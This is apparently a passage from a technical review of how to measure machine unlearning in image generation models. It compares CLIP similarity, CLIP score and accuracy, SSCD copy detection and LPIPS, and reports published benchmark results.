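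*UNO* (2025) shows why a retrained control is needed to tell recovery of forgotten data from ordinary learning. After unlearning, it gave generative models 50 updates intended to bring back the forgotten data, and counted how often the outputs showed it. The unlearned models recovered less than the retrained model did on MNIST (handwritten digits), but every unlearned model recovered more on CelebA (celebrity photos). Each figure comes from a single run with 128 samples per measurement, so small differences may be chance.

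A retrained model is the wrong standard when the retain set still contains examples of what the developer wants to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a case in which the developer knew only 10% of the images used to plant a trigger. After retraining without those images, the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the other 90% remained in the training data. A developer who wants the behaviour gone should not aim to match that model. The retrained model's score is the right target for a privacy request about particular photos, but when the goal is to remove a whole concept or a harmful behaviour, the target is its absence, and a low similarity can be a legitimate sign of success.

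### When retraining costs too much

Kaiming He and colleagues needed 31 hours on 128 TPU cores to train one large masked autoencoder. At that rate, a band of five retrained models would take 155 hours. Few testers have that much computing power, so they need to estimate the band.

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, get one from the original model. A retrained model has never seen the forget images, so it should treat them much as the original model treats similar images that it never saw. For classifiers, this gives the condition

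accuracy of unlearned model on forget images = accuracy of original model on unseen images

They also designed a measure of unlearning that needs no retrained model. Its results correlated at 0.92 with those of the standard measure, which requires one.

The same idea gives a target for CLIP similarity. The unlearned model should score about the same on the forget images as the original model does on similar held-out images. Measuring this target requires no training.

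The held-out images only need to be similar to the forget images. If the forget images show cats, other photos of cats will do, and Spartalis and colleagues even allow synthetic ones. It is more important that the retain set still contains the class. If it has no golden retrievers, a model retrained on it will have learned less about them than the original did, and the held-out score will probably be too high a target.

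This problem affects Li and colleagues' experiments because they removed whole classes. The retrained models would probably score lower than the original ones, but no published result shows by how much. The larger drops, such as the diffusion model's fall from 0.89 to 0.69, are therefore likely, but not certain, to be over-forgetting.

For whole classes, a tester could train two small models, one with the class and one without it, and measure how much their similarity scores differ. The tester could also score the original model on photos of things that were never in its training data. Both methods give only a rough target, since small models may memorise less and unfamiliar subjects may be harder or easier to complete than the forgotten class.

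Some models are designed to forget without retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built classifiers from fixed features and exact formulas, so that subtracting a record's contribution gives the same model as retraining, up to rounding. This worked in all 2,400 requests they tested. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49% when none of the features came from training data, and the approach doesn't extend to the networks that complete images.

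### What an unusually low score reveals

Over-forgetting can also expose the forget set. If a model completes most photos well but fills a few with noise, anyone with access to it can test masked photos to see which ones fail. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, because the attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

The published averages suggest how easily an outsider could tell a forgotten class from a retained one. After unlearning, the diffusion model of Li and colleagues scored 0.87 on the retain set and 0.69 on the forget set. If individual scores in both sets were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, a random retained photo would outscore a random forgotten one about 80% of the time. If the outsider averaged the scores of 20 photos from each class, the retained class would score higher more than 99.9% of the time. Real classes differ in difficulty,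 which would make this comparison less reliable, but an outsider who could see noise in the reconstructions wouldn't need to compare scores.

If a model produces noise only for one person's photos, that suggests the person was in the training data and asked for deletion. Revealing this matters much more than revealing that a model has forgotten goldfish, which may not matter. Reconstructing those photos the same way as any other unseen photos avoids revealing it.

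Language models show the same pattern. The system in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) answered a question about a forgotten email address with a string of sixes, but answered a question from the retain set with a normal date. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions also fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The paper attributes the damage to training that repeatedly pushed the model away from the old answers without giving it better ones.

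Even perfect agreement with retraining doesn't protect someone whose photo was deleted if an attacker has the model from both before and after the deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on small classifiers with exact deletion. With only the new model, the attack did no better than chance. With both models, it ranked a deleted record above another record 95% of the time when 250 records were deleted at once, and almost always when only one was. An attacker could do the same with reconstructions by looking for the photos whose CLIP similarity changed most. A developer who wants to hide the deletion itself must add noise to the model's parameters or outputs, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

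## Using CLIP measures on models prompted with text

A text-to-image model starts from a written prompt instead of a masked photo. Unlearning in these models usually means concept erasure, which stops the model from drawing a named person, object or style. Many different pictures fit the prompt "a golden retriever on a beach", so the output usually has no single real image to match. Testers use the original model's output for the same prompt and random seed as the reference image.

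As with masked images, similarity to this reference measures how much unlearning changed the picture, and an unchanged model would score 1. A large change doesn't show that unlearning removed the concept, because even a small change to the weights can produce a different composition with the same subject.

### CLIP-i, CLIP-t and CLIP accuracy

Let I be CLIP's image embedding and T its text embedding. For an unlearned model's output x, the original model's output x₀ and the prompt p, the two usual measures are

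CLIP-i = cos(I(x), I(x₀))

CLIP-t = cos(I(x), T(p))

CLIP-i is ordinary CLIP similarity measured against a generated reference image, and CLIP-t is another name for the CLIP score. Papers often multiply both by 100. The two scales aren't comparable, because CLIP's image embeddings lie some distance from its text embeddings. A CLIP-t of 30 can indicate a good match, while a CLIP-i of 60 means the two images differ a lot.

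CLIP accuracy compares an image with a target text, such as "golden retriever", and an alternative text called the anchor, such as "cat". The image counts as showing the target if its cosine similarity is higher with the target than with the anchor. If the tester already knows what the images show, CLIP accuracy is the share that this rule classifies correctly. For an unlearned model, the tester counts how many outputs are still closer to the target.

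Suppose a developer has tried to erase golden retrievers, and the prompt is "a golden retriever on a beach". These are invented scores for three possible outputs:

| Output | CLIP-i | CLIP-t | Cosine with "golden retriever" | Cosine with "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on the same beach | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Golden retriever on a different beach | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Noise | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

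Only the cat picture is a good result, since the dog is gone and the beach is still there. But if a lower CLIP-i means better erasure, the cat picture ranks last, behind a picture that still shows the dog. If a higher CLIP-t is better, the dog picture ranks first, and if a lower one is better, the noise ranks first. CLIP accuracy classifies the cat and dog pictures correctly, but it also counts the noise as a success because of a meaningless difference of 0.01.

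### Lower CLIP-i as better erasure

*Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats lower CLIP-i similarity to the original model's images as better erasure. The paper notes that existing methods usually train on a name alone, such as "Henry Cavill". It adds training on prompts that put the name in context, such as "Henry Cavill waving", and teaches the model to respond as it would to a neutral substitute in the same context. This is meant to change the person but keep the waving.

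For prompts about other celebrities, they want CLIP-i and CLIP-t to stay high. They also ask a vision-language model to rate how closely the person in each picture resembles the celebrity, and convert the ratings to percentages. These are some of the results for erasing Henry Cavill with three existing methods, AGE, UCE and ACE:

| Method | CLIP-i, Henry Cavill | Likeness, Henry Cavill | CLIP-i, other celebrities |
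|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 51.13 | 11.78% | 76.03 |
| UCE | 62.36 | 10.25% | 86.27 |
| ACE | 62.40 | 0.48% | 86.04 |
| ACE with added context | 61.53 | 0.00% | 87.01 |

AGE erased Henry Cavill far better than ACE did as measured by CLIP-i, but only ACE removed his likeness almost completely. AGE also changed the pictures of other celebrities more, so part of its low CLIP-i probably reflects changes to its images in general rather than the removal of Cavill.

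Subtracting the general change doesn't resolve the disagreement. With matched seeds, an unchanged model scores 100 on both sets, so the net drop is the CLIP-i for other celebrities minus the CLIP-i for Henry Cavill. It is 24.9 for AGE, 23.9 for UCE and 23.6 for ACE. UCE and ACE have almost the same CLIP-i on both sets, yet the likeness score is about 21 times as high for UCE. The vision-language model can make mistakes too, but a gap this large suggests that CLIP-i is a poor measure of whether a particular face is still there.

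CLIP-i is more useful for comparing two versions of the same method. Pham and colleagues added context to five methods and tested them on ten celebrities at once, and separately on the video-game character Mario. In nine of the ten comparisons, CLIP-i and likeness moved in the same direction, though by different amounts. For the method AP in the celebrity test, likeness fell by more than half, from 13.55% to 6.10%, while CLIP-i fell only from 61.14 to 60.78.

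This measure also conflicts with the purpose of the added context. If the method worked perfectly, the model would draw the same scene with a different man, and CLIP-i would stay fairly high. A tester can estimate the right value by giving the original model the prompts "a man waving" and "Henry Cavill waving" with the same seed and comparing the two pictures. A CLIP-i far below this value suggests that unlearning changed more than the person.

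### Higher CLIP scores on prompts that name the concept

*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) treats a high CLIP score on prompts that name the erased concept as a good sign. If the prompt puts Brad Pitt on a bicycle in the rain, the unlearned model should still draw the bicycle and the rain. A vision-language model checks separately whether Brad Pitt appears, and ideally he never does.

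The scores for Brad Pitt show why the second check is necessary:

| Method | Images judged free of Brad Pitt | CLIP score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| EDiff | 39% | 32.4 |
| UCE | 82% | 32.2 |
| TILDE | 98% | 27.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 99% | 26.9 |
| MACE | 100% | 17.2 |

EDiff has the highest CLIP score, but Brad Pitt still appears in 61% of its images. MACE removed him from every image by ruining the model, whose accuracy on unrelated prompts was only 2%. The two methods that removed him without damaging the model this way score between EDiff and MACE. Some drop in CLIP score is unavoidable, since a picture without Brad Pitt is a worse match for a prompt that names him.

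The CLIP score thus mixes the loss the developer intended with unintended loss. Removing the name from the text before scoring would separate them better. The tester would then compare the image with "a man on a bicycle in the rain", which an unlearned model can match fully.

Even by this criterion, TILDE doesn't always do best. The method DUO removed bananas from every image and had a CLIP score of 29.4, while TILDE removed them from 98% of images and scored 22.6.

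TILDE also uses CLIP during training. It compares each generated image with short descriptions of the concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and penalises the image if the average cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, which is 0.22 for characters. Without a threshold, it penalises harmless images too. In the Pikachu test, removing the threshold made forgetting complete but cut accuracy on related characters from 76% to 8%.

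George and colleagues use the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14, for this penalty and for the final scores, and they see the shared embedding space as an advantage. They judge forgetting with a vision-language model. Using CLIP for that would be a serious problem, because the model being trained could learn to lower that one network's score without removing the concept. A different CLIP model would still be a safer choice for the remaining scores.

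The same measure can mean opposite things even for similar prompts. When Pham and colleagues erased the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, they counted a lower CLIP-t as better erasure. They acknowledge that this can mislead, because a picture that loses the style but keeps the subject can score higher than one that changes the subject and keeps some of the style. Anyone reporting CLIP-t therefore needs to give the exact text and say whether a higher or lower score counts as success.

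### Prompts that leave the name out

An erased concept can return when the prompt only implies it. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that should have forgotten horses but draws one for "a jockey at the racetrack". CLIP-t can't reveal this failure, because a picture of a jockey on a horse fits the prompt well. The tester has to compare the image with the text "a horse" or use an object detector.

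The Mario test had the same problem. With UCE, the likeness score was 9.63% for simple prompts that named Mario, but 77.25% for prompts that described him without the name, as a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat and blue overalls.

Methods that stop such leaks tend to damage related concepts. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods and found none that both erased the target strongly and preserved related concepts well. Averaged over five targets, STEREO scored just 18.0 for preserving related concepts, though the erased concept came back on only 3.5% of indirect prompts. SEOT scored 85.1 for preservation, but the concept came back on 24.5% of indirect prompts. A test can miss both failures if it uses only prompts that name the target and retain prompts unrelated to it.

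### Testing the measures on images with known content

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested CLIP score and CLIP accuracy on images whose content they already knew. Their four targets were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The images came from three sources:

- datasets used to train detectors: WikiArt for style, the NudeNet data for nudity, and ImageNet for the objects
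- LAION, part of the training data of Stable Diffusion
- pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts with and without the target.

Each test set had equal numbers of images with and without the target, from 50 of each for ImageNet parachutes to 4,000 of each for generated nudity and Van Gogh images.

To test the CLIP score, they generated images from prompts with the target words and from the same prompts without them. They then scored both groups of images against both versions of the prompt. For nudity and Van Gogh's style, the four score distributions overlapped substantially. They concluded that the CLIP score can't reliably show whether an image still contains the target.

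Paired comparisons could still work, although this result rules out a single cut-off. Suppose scores are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the target raises each score by 0.02. A randomly chosen image with the target would then score higher than a randomly chosen image without it only about 68% of the time. Pairing the scores by prompt and seed would make the difference easier to detect, as pairing does for masked images.

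CLIP accuracy compares two texts for the same image, so it removes some of this variation. The percentages of images classified correctly were:

| Target and anchor text | Detector datasets | LAION | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with Van Gogh style" / "without Van Gogh style" | 66.40 | 70.24 | 87.03 |
| "nude" / "properly dressed" | 66.05 | 82.07 | 77.92 |
| "parachute" / "bird" | 100.00 | 99.40 | 98.55 |
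| "church" / "bird" | 100.00 | 99.90 | 99.45 |

Guessing would give 50%. The measure worked almost perfectly for the objects but much less well for nudity and style. The result varied by up to 21 percentage points depending on the source of the images.

CLIP can also make many more errors in one direction than the other. Among the generated images, it labelled 99.4% of the nudes correctly, but only 69.54% of the images it labelled "nude" were nudes. With equal numbers of nude and other images, it therefore labelled about 44% of the others "nude" as well. An unlearned model that generated only clothed figures could appear to fail almost half the time.

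The choice of anchor probably explains part of the pattern. A church looks nothing like a bird, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that CLIP accuracy could distinguish a church from a castle, which an unlearned model might well draw instead. The two Van Gogh texts differ only in "with" and "without". Wang and colleagues note that text encoders often represent a prompt like a bag of words, capturing little of how the words relate, which would make these two texts hard to distinguish.

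Liu and colleagues concluded that the results of both measures are "neither sufficient nor consistent between different unlearning tasks". To measure forgetting, they trained a classifier on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. It was 92.89% to 100% accurate across the same targets and sources, although its training images also came from those sources.

They kept the CLIP score for measuring preservation, in a form they call the CLIP Score Difference Rate (CSDR). It compares the original model's images for a prompt without the target with the unlearned model's images for the prompt that includes it. If s₀ and s are their CLIP scores against the prompt without the target, the rate is the average over all pairs of

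100 × |s₀ − s| / s₀

This removes the penalty for no longer matching the erased name. But the rate wouldn't be zero even for a perfect unlearned model, because individual images vary. If both models' scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the rate would be about 7.5%. Testers should measure this baseline by comparing two sets of images from the original model.

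The benchmark is still in use. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new erasure method on it, though it shares an author, Renyang Liu, with the benchmark paper.

### What applies to similarity between images

The accuracy figures for CLIP score and CLIP accuracy don't apply to CLIP-i or to masked reconstruction. CLIP score and CLIP accuracy depend on text embeddings and on how the tester words the prompt, and image-to-image similarity involves neither. Liu and colleagues didn't test CLIP similarity between images, so their near-perfect results for churches and poor results for nudity are not evidence for or against it.

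Their classifier offers some indirect evidence. It detected nudity and Van Gogh's style well using only CLIP's image features, so those features must contain the relevant information. Cosine similarity may still miss that information because it combines all directions, including those that reflect the background and composition, while a trained classifier can give most weight to the few directions that matter for nudity.

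The warning about image sources probably does carry over: a threshold or floor measured on real photos may not suit generated pictures.

The conflict between CLIP-i and likeness is more relevant because CLIP-i uses the same formula as the reconstruction test. On either measure, a low score can come from changes unrelated to the forgotten content, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much of a person's face they restore. The problem may be smaller for masked images if the tester pastes the visible pixels back, because then only the filled-in region can change, rather than the whole picture, as with a text prompt.

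## Image details that CLIP similarity misses

Memorised content often consists of details that a caption would leave out, such as a chip in a golden retriever's name tag. CLIP learned from captions, so its embeddings are least reliable for these details. A reconstruction that shows a different dog on the same beach can have a high similarity to the original, while a damaged reconstruction can have a low similarity even though the tag is still legible.

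### Why captions decide what the embedding keeps

CLIP's training rewards only features that help match an image to its caption rather than to the others in the batch. If the caption is "our dog at the beach", encoding the dog and the beach helps, but encoding the dog's tag doesn't. Training doesn't penalise the network for encoding the tag, but the embedding has only several hundred numbers to represent the whole image.

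Training on captions gives CLIP little reason to encode details that captions leave out. "Golden retriever" fits thousands of dogs, so the caption gives no reason to encode which dog it is. Celebrities are an exception because captions name them. The number of dogs matters only if another caption in the batch describes a similar scene with a different number. Captions seldom say which side of the picture something is on or describe the weave of a blanket. Large lettering is another exception because web captions often repeat it, but they rarely include the small print on a tag.

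*Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) argues that, for models that redraw a particular subject in new scenes, CLIP similarity follows coarse appearance and can miss finer signs of identity. It also rises when the background, lighting or pose matches. Crowded scenes make the problem worse. In *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), the cosine between a photo and the name of one object in it fell as the number of objects grew. Beyond six to eight objects, the photos scored about the same as random noise. That test compared images with text, but it suggests that one memorised object in a busy photo may have little influence on the embedding.

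### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about the differences they saw in 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, so the differences were obvious.

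"Eyes Wide Shut? Exploring the Visual Shortcomings of Multimodal LLMs" examines pairs of visibly different images whose CLIP embeddings have a similarity above 0.95. It groups the differences into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of a specific feature, an object's state, count, position, colour, structure, text and viewpoint. In an unlearning test, a score of 0.95 would look like an excellent reconstruction, even if one of these details were wrong. Because the pairs were selected for their high scores, they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

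CLIP similarity is consistently poor at capturing whether an object is on the left or the right. The What'sUp benchmark contains pairs of photos that differ in this way. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* reports that the two photos have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 and that CLIP does no better than chance at telling them apart. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that uses the same image encoder, does so with nearly 100% accuracy, so the encoder does retain the object's position. LLaVA receives a separate output for each patch of the image, while CLIP similarity uses a single vector per image.

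*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found a similar weakness with simple coloured shapes. When colour was held fixed, most retrieval errors came from a few similar-looking shapes, especially pentagons and hexagons.

Larger and later encoders do better, but still fail on most of the hard cases. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten of them on 135 pairs, 15 for each pattern. To get a pair right, the encoder had to match both images with the correct descriptions, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. These are five of the results:

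| Encoder | Parameters | Pairs right, out of 135 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.4 billion | 26 | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 34 | 25.2% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5.0 billion | 45 | 33.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 0.9 billion | 51 | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 53 | 39.3% |

The OpenAI model came last partly because the search for pairs used a CLIP model of that type. *Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that scale helps with only two patterns, colour and state. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, though, so a single pair changes its score by 6.67 percentage points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting individual categories for that reason. In that paper's test, published in October 2026, SigLIP scored 39.26% overall, or 53 pairs.

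Some developers have tried to fix this problem. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP using a model that generates images from CLIP embeddings, and it beat the original encoders on this benchmark. SigLIP 2 adds training tasks, such as predicting masked parts of the image, that make the encoder retain local features (*FineViT*, 2026). However, Herzog and Wang found that SigLIP and SigLIP 2 gave almost identical distributions of cosine similarities for images of the same class and of different classes. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a newer encoder has fixed image-to-image similarity, especially since the 135-pair benchmark compares images only with text. A tester can check by scoring pairs of photos that differ only in the detail that matters.

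### A false alarm and a missed memory

Suppose the embedding of the dog photo consists of four parts at right angles to each other, and their squared lengths add up to 1:

- 0.50 for what nearly all photos share
- 0.40 for a golden retriever on a beach
- 0.08 for incidental features such as pose and light
- 0.02 for the chipped tag.

If a reconstruction keeps some of these parts and replaces the rest with unrelated ones of the same length, its cosine with the photo is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts it keeps. The mask hides the dog's head and collar, and the tester pastes the visible pixels back. Even with noise in the hole, the dog's body and the beach remain visible, so we assume that the reconstruction preserves half of the second part.

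| What fills the hole | CLIP similarity | Chipped tag restored |
|---|---|---|
| Another retriever's head, plain tag | 0.90 | No |
| Another retriever's head, chipped tag | 0.92 | Yes |
| Noise | 0.70 | No |
| Noise around a legible chipped tag | 0.72 | Yes |

The first row is a false positive because the model has generated a different dog, but a tester looking for memorised content would see 0.90 and conclude that the model still retains the photo. The last row is a false negative because 0.72 looks like successful forgetting, even though the tag, the one thing the owner wanted removed, is still there. In this example, the tag changes the score by 0.02, and a convincing dog changes it by 0.20.

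The four shares are invented, and real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but any detail with a small share of the embedding will cause the same two errors. If the aim was to remove golden retrievers as a class, the first row is not a false alarm, because the model can still generate one.

A broken picture is a particularly weak sign of forgetting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, found that memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 often come out visibly damaged with the model's default sampler, PNDM, while other images look normal. At each step, the sampler combines the model's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it:

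ε = ε_without + w (ε_with − ε_without)

For a memorised prompt, the prediction with the prompt is unusually large. The guidance weight w amplifies it, so the sampler takes steps that are too big and the image breaks up. With a different sampler, DDIM, the final image can look plausible even though the steps are still abnormal. Huang and colleagues show that memorising an image can cause a model to produce damaged output, but they didn't test unlearned models or masked photos, so nobody knows how often this happens after unlearning.

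### CLIP and features trained to find copies

Unlike CLIP, the copy detector SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) learns to match an image with altered versions of itself and to separate it from all other images, including those of the same subject. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP, SSCD and eight other image encoders on ten datasets. Each encoder ranked images by similarity to a query and was scored by mean average precision (mAP), which reaches 100 when every correct match ranks above every wrong one.

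Some datasets contained different photos of the same thing. In others, the researchers had pasted part of one image into another, or kept that part and had a diffusion model redraw the rest of the image.

| What the query and its match share | CLIP | SSCD |
|---|---|---|
| The same Paris building in different photos | 68.9 | 45.8 |
| The same object in different settings | 73.2 | 53.5 |
| A square patch pasted into another image | 59.5 | 89.8 |
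| An altered object or background, pasted into another image | 20.4 | 67.0 |
| Half the image, with the other half redrawn | 47.5 | 99.9 |
| A patch covering 20%, with the rest redrawn | 8.8 | 96.1 |

The first two rows show the false alarm and the last shows the missed memory. CLIP is better at recognising the same building from another angle, which makes it worse for proving that a model copied a particular photo. When only a fifth of the original image survives, CLIP almost never ranks the match highly, while SSCD nearly always does.

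Networks trained to classify images by subject also did badly on the last test, scoring 10 to 15, so captions aren't the only cause. After 50 rounds of training on collages, the score of an encoder called MoCo rose from 20.6 to 47.0. Encoders seem to need to be trained to recognise fragments, whatever else they learn.

Somepalli and colleagues also point out a limit of any score based on one vector per image. Suppose a picture copies a car from one photo and a tree from an unrelated one. If its embedding is close to both photos' embeddings, those two must also be close to each other, by the triangle inequality. In tests by Liang and colleagues, unrelated photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, which is an angle of 62°. A picture that combines two photos 62° apart must be at least 31° from one of them, so its similarity to that photo can't exceed 0.86, however exact the copying.

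Somepalli and colleagues found this kind of partial copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave the model the captions of 9,000 training images, and about 170 outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image. In several of the copies, the model had reused only the background or a single object. They searched 12 million images, under 0.6% of the training data, so the true number of copies was probably higher.

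SSCD has its own errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that images with simple textures can score high without being copies. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) showed that SSCD scores drop when a model reproduces part of a training image and varies the rest. This drop is consistent with the 96.1 in the table because a match ranks first if it scores higher than the other candidates, even if its score is below a fixed threshold.

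Later work therefore tries to measure how much of an image a model has reused. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) uses test pairs with full, 50%, 25% and no overlap. Whole-image copy measures detected broad resemblance but were less reliable when the reuse was partial. Among pairs that received the top rating from one such measure, the paper's new measure of reuse ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) separates the foreground from the background and compares each with the training image.

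In 2026, research on memorisation in text-to-image models often uses CLIP to check that an image matches its prompt, rather than to measure memorisation. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) both use CLIP only for this check and measure memorisation with SSCD. One exception is *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), which combines CLIP with measures of patch layout and texture so that one measure can compensate when another is ambiguous.

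### Noise, blur and missing content

Several unlearning methods fill the hole with noise, so a tester needs to know how CLIP responds to noise itself. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, damaged ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos in ten ways, at five strengths each, and computed the cosine between the clean and damaged versions with CLIP ViT-B/16. They also recorded how often classifiers that use this embedding still named the right class. These are some of the results for one classifier:

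| Damage to the photo | CLIP similarity to the clean photo | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% |
| Block covering 10% of the image | 0.86 | 60% |
| Block covering 30% of the image | 0.81 | 47% |
| 1% of pixels lost at random | 0.87 | 58% |
| 7% of pixels lost at random | 0.73 | 35% |
| Gaussian noise, mildest | 0.86 | 54% |
| Gaussian noise, harshest | 0.59 | 5% |
| JPEG compression, harshest | 0.74 | 24% |

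Losing 7% of the pixels at random lowers CLIP similarity more than covering 30% of the picture with a block, even though a person can still make out nearly everything in the speckled picture and the block may hide the whole subject. Pixel error doesn't explain the difference, since the block causes about four times as much squared error. A likely reason is that scattered dead pixels affect every patch the encoder processes, whereas a block leaves most patches intact.

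Noise isn't uniquely harmful, though. In measurements by Zhang and colleagues at roughly equal pixel error, similarity was 0.68 for motion blur, 0.73 for randomly lost pixels, 0.75 for Gaussian noise and 0.85 for pixels lost in a regular grid. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, tested nine changes on about 13,000 photos and found that noise moved the embedding furthest. Their comparison is less fair because their blur was mild and their noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 44% to 88% of the full brightness range.

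A drop in CLIP similarity can reflect lost meaning or lost image quality, and the score alone doesn't show which. Classifier accuracy and similarity generally fall together, so the cosine tracks how well CLIP's embedding identifies the subject. But at a similarity of about 0.75, accuracy ranged from 24% for JPEG compression to 38% for small scattered blocks. The classifier also depends on CLIP, so it can fail where a person wouldn't. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a cockatoo is clearly visible under black and white specks, but the classifier labels it an egret.

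This matters most when the unlearned model redraws the whole picture and the tester doesn't paste the real pixels back. A grainy reconstruction that restores the dog and its tag could then score below a clean one with a grey square where the dog's head should be. A tester who takes the lowest similarity as the most forgetting would wrongly conclude that the model behind the grainy image forgot more.

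Blurring both pictures before scoring them can help. *To Add or Not to Add* (2026) uses this idea to judge new training images. It embeds each image twice, once as it is and once after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1/32 of the image's width, so that noise alone doesn't make a relevant image look irrelevant. For a 256-pixel image, the standard deviation is 8 pixels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, this blur reduces it by a factor of

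2√π × 8 ≈ 28

while the coarse shape of a dog's head survives. If similarity recovers after blurring, much of the original drop came from grain. If it stays low, the hole probably lacks the subject. The floor images need the same blur.

Blurring removes a name tag along with the noise, so it can't show whether the tag survived. Even without added blur, CLIP similarity depends only partly on fine detail. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026), shrinking paintings from 336 to 112 pixels and enlarging them again changed the embeddings only moderately. A model could therefore lose or retain much memorised texture with little effect on the score.

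### Where CLIP similarity works well

The same insensitivity is useful when the subject matters most. A model may complete a photo of a dog correctly but shift the head by a few pixels or change the light slightly. Pixel-by-pixel measures penalise these harmless differences heavily. *Semantic Similarity Score for Measuring Visual Similarity at Semantic Level* (2024) tested several measures on generated variations of photos. Traditional pixel measures gave extremely low scores even to variations with the same meaning, while a CLIP-based score fell as the meaning moved further from the original.

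CLIP's rankings also tend to agree with those of other encoders that compare subjects. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) evaluated models that place a given subject in a new video. Its CLIP similarity rankings had correlations of 0.81 to 1.00 with its main rankings, which used other encoders. Measuring CLIP similarity also takes little compute.

For class unlearning, a tester can make the measure depend even more on an image's subject. Herzog and Wang embed texts of the form "a photo of a goldfish" for all the ImageNet classes and find the main directions in which these embeddings vary. They then compare images only along those directions, which removes much of the background and incidental detail. This suits a test of whether the model can still draw a goldfish, but a test for memorised content would miss even more detail.

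CLIP similarity is therefore enough to support a claim that a model no longer completes recognisable pictures of a class, if the score falls close to the floor on held-out photos, holds steady on the retain set and stays low after blurring. A low score on a clean-looking reconstruction also rules out a memorised copy of the whole photo in that run, because an undamaged, near-exact copy can't score low. A claim that the model has forgotten a particular person's face, a name tag or any other part of a photo needs a measure that can detect that part.

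## Other tests to run alongside CLIP similarity

CLIP similarity shows whether a reconstruction has roughly the right subject. Other tests can detect an exact copy, a particular face, or a sign that the model still responds to an image as it does to training data. Most of them use reconstructions already generated, so they add little extra work. They need the same controls as CLIP similarity: scores for the original model, for held-out images and for the retain set.

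### Pixel distance and LPIPS

The simplest check is the mean squared error (MSE) between the hidden pixels and the model's predictions for them. An error near zero over a large, detailed region is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is unlikely to predict thousands of pixels correctly without having memorised them.

A moderate error is harder to interpret because MSE favours blur. If the plausible fillings of a hole vary around their average with variance σ² per pixel, a blurry filling equal to that average has an expected error of σ². A sharp filling drawn at random from the plausible ones has an expected error of 2σ², because its own variation adds to the photo's. A masked autoencoder can therefore have a lower MSE than MAGE without restoring more of the photo.

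LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) tolerates small shifts better than MSE does. Despite its name, it is a distance, so higher values mean the images differ more. It runs both images through an image classifier and compares their features at several layers:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ meanₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗₚ(x) − φₗₚ(y))‖²

Here φₗₚ is the feature vector at layer l and position p, scaled to length 1. The weights wₗ come from training on people's judgements of which images look alike. The tester can average only over positions inside the hole, although features near the hole's edge also depend on visible pixels.

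LPIPS measures how much a picture changed, whatever the change was. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared the outputs with the original model's and had a vision-language model name the person in each image:

| Method | LPIPS, erased | LPIPS, retained | Recognised, erased | Recognised, retained |
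|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| ESD | 0.545 | 0.544 | 23.0% | 12.9% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.540 | 0.537 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RECE | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CEASE (proposed method) | 0.478 | 0.271 | 3.5% | 65.9% |

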